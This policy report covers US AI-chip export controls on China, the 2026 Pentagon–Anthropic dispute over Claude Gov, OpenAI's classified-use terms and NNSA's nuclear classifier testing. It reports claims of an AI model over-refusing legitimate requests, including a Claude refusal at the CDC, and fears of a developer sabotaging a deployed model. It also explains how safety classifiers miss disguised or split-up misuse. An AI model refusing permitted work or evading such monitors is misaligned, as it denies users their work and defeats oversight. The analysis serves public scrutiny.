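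Under an older test, which concerns the buyer, suppliers have needed a licence since 2020 to send a long list of goods to a Chinese "military end user". The term covers the armed forces, the national police and intelligence bodies, and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, which might include a software company with one army contract.

Both tests depend on what the supplier knows. In law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot simply avoid asking. But secrecy directly weakens both controls, because an exporter can much more easily be honestly ignorant when a Chinese centre hides a supercomputer or a military customer.

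The remaining test avoids the problem because it depends only on the chip. It uses total processing performance, which is how many trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China.

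| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bits | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 |
| LX2, at 16 bits | 241 | 16 | 3,856 |
| LX2, at 8 bits | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |

Multiplying speed by bit length keeps a chipmaker from gaining by quoting a different precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score hardly changes. The LX2 is an exception, and its score is above the threshold if Dongarra's 8-bit figure is right. A foreign factory that depends on American technology would then need a licence to make it for China. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, still thinks the rules leave a gap for general-purpose processors like this one. A somewhat slower version would fall below the threshold.

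At first, the export control covered a high-performance chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so NVIDIA sold versions with slower links to China. The Commerce Department dropped that condition in October 2023 and added a measure of performance per square millimetre, so that makers could not avoid the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one. It also created a lower tier of controls that started at a total processing performance of 2,400. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which fell below that threshold at 2,368.

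The formula leaves out memory. An H20 does arithmetic at less than a sixth of an H100's speed but reads its memory slightly faster. When a trained AI model answers questions, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating, so the H20 was better at that job than its score suggests.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA disclosed a $5.5 billion charge (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. There was very little revenue because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

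President Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, whose score is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the threshold. The department kept the threshold but, from January 2026, reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. China could receive no more than half the quantity that NVIDIA shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government would also collect a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

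The argument for selling was that refusing to sell had backfired. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that Chinese companies would develop their own AI chips more slowly if they could buy good American chips a generation behind the best.

Shipments of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China were slow to start. In February 2026, NVIDIA had a licence to export a small number but had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them in, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but NVIDIA had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

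NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be about 70,000 to 95,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, relaying Reuters, reported that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

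On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. The day before, the US administration had issued rules targeting foreign data centres that give Chinese customers access to advanced American chips over the internet. The investment bank Jefferies thought the rules could cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales the next year, though Kress said other buyers would take the chips. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

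Many members of Congress wanted stricter limits than the President did. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet, which the November rules also address. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips much as it can block arms sales.

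### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They announced the case the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

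At $30,000 per chip, the Texas case involved about 5,000 chips. Either prosecutors are catching a small part of the trade or the middle estimate is too high, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which.

### Checking where a chip is

After officials inspect a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore and find the chips in place, the owner can still move them. Some legislators therefore want chips to verify their location repeatedly.

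The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key, which its maker stored inside it, and returns the signature. The server measures how long this takes. Only the chip with that key can produce the right signature, and nobody can prepare it in advance because the number is new each time. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

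Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so a reply in 10 milliseconds rules out Guangzhou. The test is harder to pass in Taipei because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 kilometres away, and a server in Taipei would need a reply within 2.5 milliseconds to rule it out. Indirect cables and busy equipment add delays in real networks, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, and an honest owner with a bad connection could be mistaken for a smuggler.

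The method also works only if nobody has extracted the key and put it in another device near the server. Even then, it shows only where the chip is. A Chinese company may be using a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip's reply would be the same whether the company was training a shopping assistant or simulating a missile. Investigators would need customer records to identify the user and other evidence to determine what the chip is computing.

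Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. The bill would require location checks on controlled AI chips within 180 days of enactment and require exporters to report diverted chips. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

NVIDIA opposes compulsory tracking or shut-off features in its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit them. In December 2025, it confirmed that it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. NVIDIA's objection is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a signed reply, which gives the server no power over the chip. Because installation is voluntary, the software will mostly report on the owners least likely to smuggle.

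### The back-door dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "back-door" risks in the H20, meaning hidden features that might let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. The regulator pointed to the American proposals for location checks and claimed that unnamed American experts had said the technology was ready. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

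NVIDIA denied the accusation, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote a few days later that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. This is probably true of the H20. The bill that alarmed the regulator had not become law, and NVIDIA had billions of dollars to lose if someone found such a feature. But Crypto AG's managers had issued similar denials, so a Chinese official who knew that company's history had good reason not to rely on NVIDIA's. Beijing also had a commercial motive for doubt, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

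The terms of the H200 deal made the suspicion worse. Washington required the chips to pass through the United States so that a laboratory could test them and the government could collect its tariff. According to Engadget, Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with them on the way. A British-style arrangement, in which Chinese specialists examined the design and then checked that the finished chips matched it, could have eased some of this worry, but NVIDIA would have had to show its designs to a government that was supporting its competitors.

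### Do controls drive programmes into secrecy?

Dongarra speculated in 2023 that a Chinese machine ranked first in the TOP500 might provoke the United States to restrict more technology, and insideHPC called this the consensus explanation for why China does not disclose its fastest supercomputers. If this is right, export controls have deprived American analysts of a free and fairly reliable measure of Chinese computing that was updated twice a year.

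The record only partly fits this. China submitted TaihuLight in 2016, the year after the United States refused Intel's licence, and Qian was still describing prototypes in 2018. China then submitted LineShine in 2026, when the controls were much stricter than in 2019, so controls alone evidently did not determine whether China published.

Dependence on foreign suppliers explains the pattern better. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Phytium's processors but stopped taking its orders after the 2021 listing, so China had a supplier to lose. TaihuLight and LineShine both used Chinese designs, which gave Washington less to cut off. Even so, LineShine's builders have not named the factory, as one would expect if they still feared losing part of the supply chain. This explanation is an inference, because no Chinese official has publicly explained the policy.

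China probably had two exascale computers in 2021, a year before the United States had one in the ranking. If the early controls were meant to keep China from building such machines at all, they failed, but they do seem to have caused delay. Kahaner reported in 2021 that Shenzhen had planned a two-exaflop computer for 2022, using processors based on a design from the American company AMD, until the 2019 listings cut off the licence. Work on LineShine began in 2023, and the machine appeared in the same centre in 2026, with about the same speed. If LineShine replaced the earlier project, the listings delayed China by up to four years, though ordinary engineering trouble may account for some of that time.

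There is a stronger case that the later controls on AI chips worked. LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work, with 7.92 exaflops compared with El Capitan's 16.7, and it contains no advanced AI chips. Goodrich told Reuters that China hoped the world would see the ranking, decide that controls are useless and "ignore the details". He has a point about the details, but a country can run many weapons simulations on a computer that is mediocre at AI, and weapons simulation was the reason for the first listings.

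The H200 sales did not support the argument, made by critics of export controls, that trade would keep China dependent on American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, noted that China had largely refused delivery even before NVIDIA stopped shipping. Beijing may have learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case the controls contributed to the refusal, but lifting them for one chip did not reverse it.

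## Commercial AI models on American classified networks

A chipmaker often cannot tell who is using its chips in a foreign data centre, or for what. AI companies that supply their own government have a similar problem, because few of the people who build a model can see what it does on a classified network. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought publicly over who should control such a model. The lawsuits that followed led to two conflicting rulings and revealed in unusual detail how a commercial model operates on classified networks.

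### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

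Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of the technical facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, who had a strong incentive to show that the company had little control, but the government did not contradict those statements when it had the chance.

Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once in use, the model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon decides whether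 to install the replacement.

Anthropic relies on training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy to prevent harm in the commercial version of Claude. The training makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so they are useful only if somebody in the government or at a contractor looks at them.

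The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that only the contract enforced these prohibitions. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out. Training was therefore Anthropic's only real influence on what Claude did on classified networks, and that influence ended when the company handed the model over.

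The Pentagon seemed comfortable with this for a year. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached an agreement for classified use on 27 February 2026 and published some of the terms the next day. The company claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

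| | Claude Gov, from undisputed court evidence | OpenAI's models, from the company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety classifiers |
| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards |
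| Company staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Contract | Two prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes", with limits that refer to law and policy |

In theory, OpenAI would see much more than Anthropic did. OpenAI also complained that other companies relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair criticism of Claude Gov.

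But OpenAI's contract gives it less to enforce. The Pentagon may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extract gives a date for one policy, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but contains no general statement that later changes do not count. The full contract may contain one.

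On 2 March OpenAI announced tighter wording on surveillance, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepted that this covers tracking people with data bought from companies. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the system. The word "intentionally" means the wording does not cover unintended surveillance, and one of Anthropic's stated worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

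### Can OpenAI verify its own limits?

OpenAI claimed that its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody violated its limits on use, partly by running and updating safety classifiers. A safety classifier estimates how likely a prompt or answer is to involve a prohibited use, and flags or blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

A classifier works best when the misuse is obvious from the text, as when an analyst asks for the names of everyone at a protest in Ohio. It may miss misuse by an analyst who pastes in ten thousand numbered records and asks which of them belong to the same person, because it cannot determine whether the records describe Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

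Weapons raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only terms rule out. A drone does need one if it must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a working link could take orders from a distant computer, with a model in the cloud picking targets and other software passing them on. A classifier might detect the list of targets but not whether a person checked it.

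Rare misuse is hard to find even with a good classifier. Suppose staff send ten million prompts, of which 100 are prohibited, and the classifier catches 90% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will produce about 10,090 flags, of which only 90 will be correct. Someone with the right clearance then has to review every flag and know enough about each operation to recognise the prohibited prompts.

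Outsiders can read the published clauses and notice if OpenAI changes them, but they cannot check whether the classifiers are running, what they catch, whether anybody acts on the flags, or how much the cleared staff may tell colleagues at headquarters. OpenAI's checks would be partly independent of the Pentagon, although the government decides which OpenAI employees get clearances and what they need to know. Because the checks would not be independent of OpenAI, the public has to take the company's word for the results. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the public might not learn why the deal had ended.

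### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule in a memorandum that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

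Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by then negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wanted the weapons limit because Anthropic did not think Claude could do the job reliably, and a mistake could be grave. He wanted the surveillance limit because he thought AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency that lawfully buys billions of location records can do little with them by hand, but a model might use them to trace each person's movements. If that is right, a promise to obey the law would not be enough to prevent such surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed with the limits.

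Hegseth met him on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

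Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

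### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier has no authority to decide how the military uses its products. Congress makes the laws on weapons and surveillance, the President commands the armed forces, and courts and inspectors general exist to deal with abuses. A company that makes artillery shells does not choose where the army fires them. A general also cannot safely plan around a condition that a supplier might interpret differently once the fighting starts.

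As an example, Michael told the court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. They were probably trying to be flexible, but an officer responding to incoming missiles would not have time to call a vendor. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

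The other argument is about reliability. Developers train models to refuse some kinds of request, and a model trained this way may also refuse legitimate requests that resemble them. Its operator cannot inspect the model to find out when this will happen. The Pentagon can test the model beforehand, but testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, just as they can miss a kill switch in a chip. Even well-meant safety training could therefore make a military system fail when someone needs it. Michael went further in his memorandum, warning that Anthropic might deliberately disable or alter Claude during an operation.

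The Pentagon also had a reason to want more than the end of its own contract with Anthropic, because Claude would have stayed in the supply chain through products that contractors sold to the military. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael making this point on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two in the court record, which cover only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

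The argument about authority is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, and nobody in the case denied that it could. The evidence that Claude was unreliable or that Anthropic might sabotage it is much weaker. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

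### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue in her case, section 3252 of title 10, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She held that this definition covers secret attacks but not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

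She also found that the Pentagon had not followed its own procedure. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters to the committees. The government conceded that no statute supported his order that contractors cut all commercial ties.

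Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before making the designation. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short pause, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

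On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary", and covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

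MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) quotes the judge's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also thought prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough.

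Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but it does not explain why Lin saw retaliation where Katsas saw an ordinary disagreement over terms. The judges also gave different weight to Anthropic's role in training the model. By the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority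 thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" is hard to confine to Anthropic, because any company that trains a model to refuse something shapes its operation in the same way. OpenAI's published terms, which the Pentagon accepted, would give it more power over a running system than Anthropic ever had, since OpenAI can update its classifiers while the model is in use. OpenAI's agreement to "all lawful purposes", rather than its technical ability to interfere, apparently set the two companies apart.

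Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In the meantime, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the commercial boycott, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

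### Replacing Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused because they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in that conflict, the war with Iran, even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

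Switching models is difficult for a contractor because its software may depend on prompts that work well with Claude and badly with a rival, and the replacement needs its own testing and security approval. Trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. In November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. That statement does not exclude other uses.

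In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department said it wanted to avoid dependence on any one vendor. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to do without a company that insists on limits. More than 1.3 million department staff had used GenAI.mil in five months.

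All eight agreements are for "lawful operational use", but the announcement does not include the contracts. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the other companies accepted those terms and run their own classifiers, or hand over a model without being able to monitor its use afterwards, as Anthropic did. The announcement also does not mention OpenAI's classifiers or its claim to verify that its limits are followed, so it neither confirms nor disproves that claim.

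In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The NSA reportedly also has a contract with Anthropic that limits what the agency may do with Americans' data. If so, the agency has accepted a restriction similar to one that Hegseth rejected. Anthropic would still need to see much more than it could with Claude Gov to know whether the agency was complying.

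### Training on classified data

Anthropic trained Claude Gov before handing it over. The Pentagon reportedly plans to go further and have companies train models on classified data, which would change what the models contain and who can examine them.

When an analyst pastes a secret report into a prompt, the model uses the report to answer, but its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, do not change. Training changes the weights, and a model can memorise parts of its training text, which a user may later be able to extract. The Pentagon would therefore have to protect a model trained on classified documents as carefully as the most sensitive document it was trained on.

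Training a model on classified reports also makes need-to-know rules harder to enforce. A filing system can check whether an officer may open a particular report, but a model trained on thousands of reports cannot reliably tell one officer what a report contained and keep it from another. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, but this would cost more and leave each model with less training data. It could instead keep the reports in a database and let a model that wasn't trained on them read only those the user is allowed to see. This would preserve need to know, but the model would retain nothing from the reports.

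Training a model on classified data would also make earlier tests less useful. Further training can weaken refusals the model has learned, even if nobody intends it, and only cleared people could examine the new version. The developer's engineers might have to do the work themselves inside a secure building. They would then have more influence over the finished model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, but they could not discuss most of what they found with the colleagues who built the original.

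## How governments test and inspect AI under classification

Anthropic could not read what analysts typed into Claude Gov, so only the government itself or Congress could check how they used it. The government has put much effort into finding out whether members of the public could use a commercial model to help build a nuclear weapon, but the offices that check the armed forces' own weapons and AI are short of staff.

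### Testing Claude on nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024. Its experts red-teamed the model by trying to make it reveal dangerous information. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to its successor, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before.

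A company can hire chemists or hackers to test its model, but few people without a clearance know how a modern warhead works. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

Test questions can be as sensitive as their answers. If a tester asks Claude whether a certain alloy would stop a certain component from cracking, anyone who reads the question learns that the component tends to crack. The marking scheme is even more sensitive because it contains the right answers. Scores can also reveal sensitive information. If officials announced that Claude had answered question 14 correctly, a reader who put the same question to Claude would know that its answer was true and not a plausible invention.

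NNSA and Anthropic therefore needed a way to use secret expertise to filter ordinary conversations. Over a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic built a safety classifier from the list. To test it, the developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic used artificial prompts to protect its customers' privacy.

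Each side kept private most of what it wanted to. NNSA could mark a prompt as worrying without explaining the physics. A yes-or-no mark carries at most one bit of information, so 300 marks carry at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of plain text. The list of indicators must reveal more, since it shows what the agency looks for.

### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a classifier judges correctly, so it depends on both the detection rate (the share of dangerous prompts it catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake).

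If there were exactly 300 prompts and half were dangerous, 96% accuracy means the classifier got 12 wrong. If all 12 were dangerous prompts it missed, its detection rate was 92% and it raised no false alarms. If all 12 were harmless prompts it flagged, it caught every dangerous prompt but had a false-alarm rate of 8%. Physics students would much prefer the first result, while NNSA might prefer the second.

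A test of this size also cannot establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 150 in the test. If misuse is rare, a 2% rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones, as it would for OpenAI's classifiers.

The origin of the prompts is a bigger worry. Someone trying to build a weapon may disguise a request or spread it over several accounts in ways the developers did not imagine. NNSA also both supplied the indicators and confirmed the verdicts, so it may not have noticed if something was missing from its list. Anthropic said early results from real Claude conversations were good, but a low number of flags could mean either that few people are asking about weapons or that the classifier is missing those who do.

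Outsiders can check very little of this. They can send Claude suspicious prompts but cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model's own training, and they do not know what a complete list of indicators would contain. NNSA is a more reassuring examiner than the NSA was for the Clipper chip, because it has no obvious reason to want the filter to fail. A second team of cleared physicists, writing its own prompts without seeing the list, would provide better evidence. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers may be able to repeat the work.

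Two civilian bodies test frontier models more broadly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the agency that recruited the Clipper reviewers, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry. Both have tested models before release. When their tests draw on secret knowledge, they face the same problem as NNSA, because publishing the test questions is riskier than publishing the results.

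### Fewer weapons testers

The Pentagon's checks on its own equipment are much older. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Some of the weapons the office oversees now use AI to recognise targets.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen from its low of 30 to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but the recovery varied by team. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and regained only one. The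 office also closed a directorate that covered emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed its oversight. Each authorised civilian post still had more programmes to cover, about 3.8 in January 2026 compared with 2.1 before the staff cuts. Staff told GAO that they had to take on programmes in fields they did not know, and GAO identified a particular gap in electronic warfare expertise.

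The office sees even less of the Pentagon's fast track, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, or about 14%. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff, who had an interest in arguing for a bigger office, feared that the armed services might choose the fast track to avoid the tests that the law requires for major programmes. Some prototypes may not need an outside tester, but 14% is low for a growing route.

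Classification added to the difficulty because testers may read the most sensitive results only in secure rooms, and GAO found that the office had lost some of that space. The office also lost access for about two months to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, because Hegseth had stopped the contractor's work.

Hegseth's reasons were cost and speed. He wrote that the office did redundant work that no law required, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow testing can lead to deaths as well as expense, because soldiers may wait years for a better weapon. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* described the wider reforms as both a challenge and an opportunity, and favoured combining tests to avoid repeating them.

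The department has provided much less evidence that the office can do its job at this size. Senator Warren's office (2026) published an August 2026 letter asking Hegseth what analysis the cuts were based on and who had calculated the savings. Congress had separately told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

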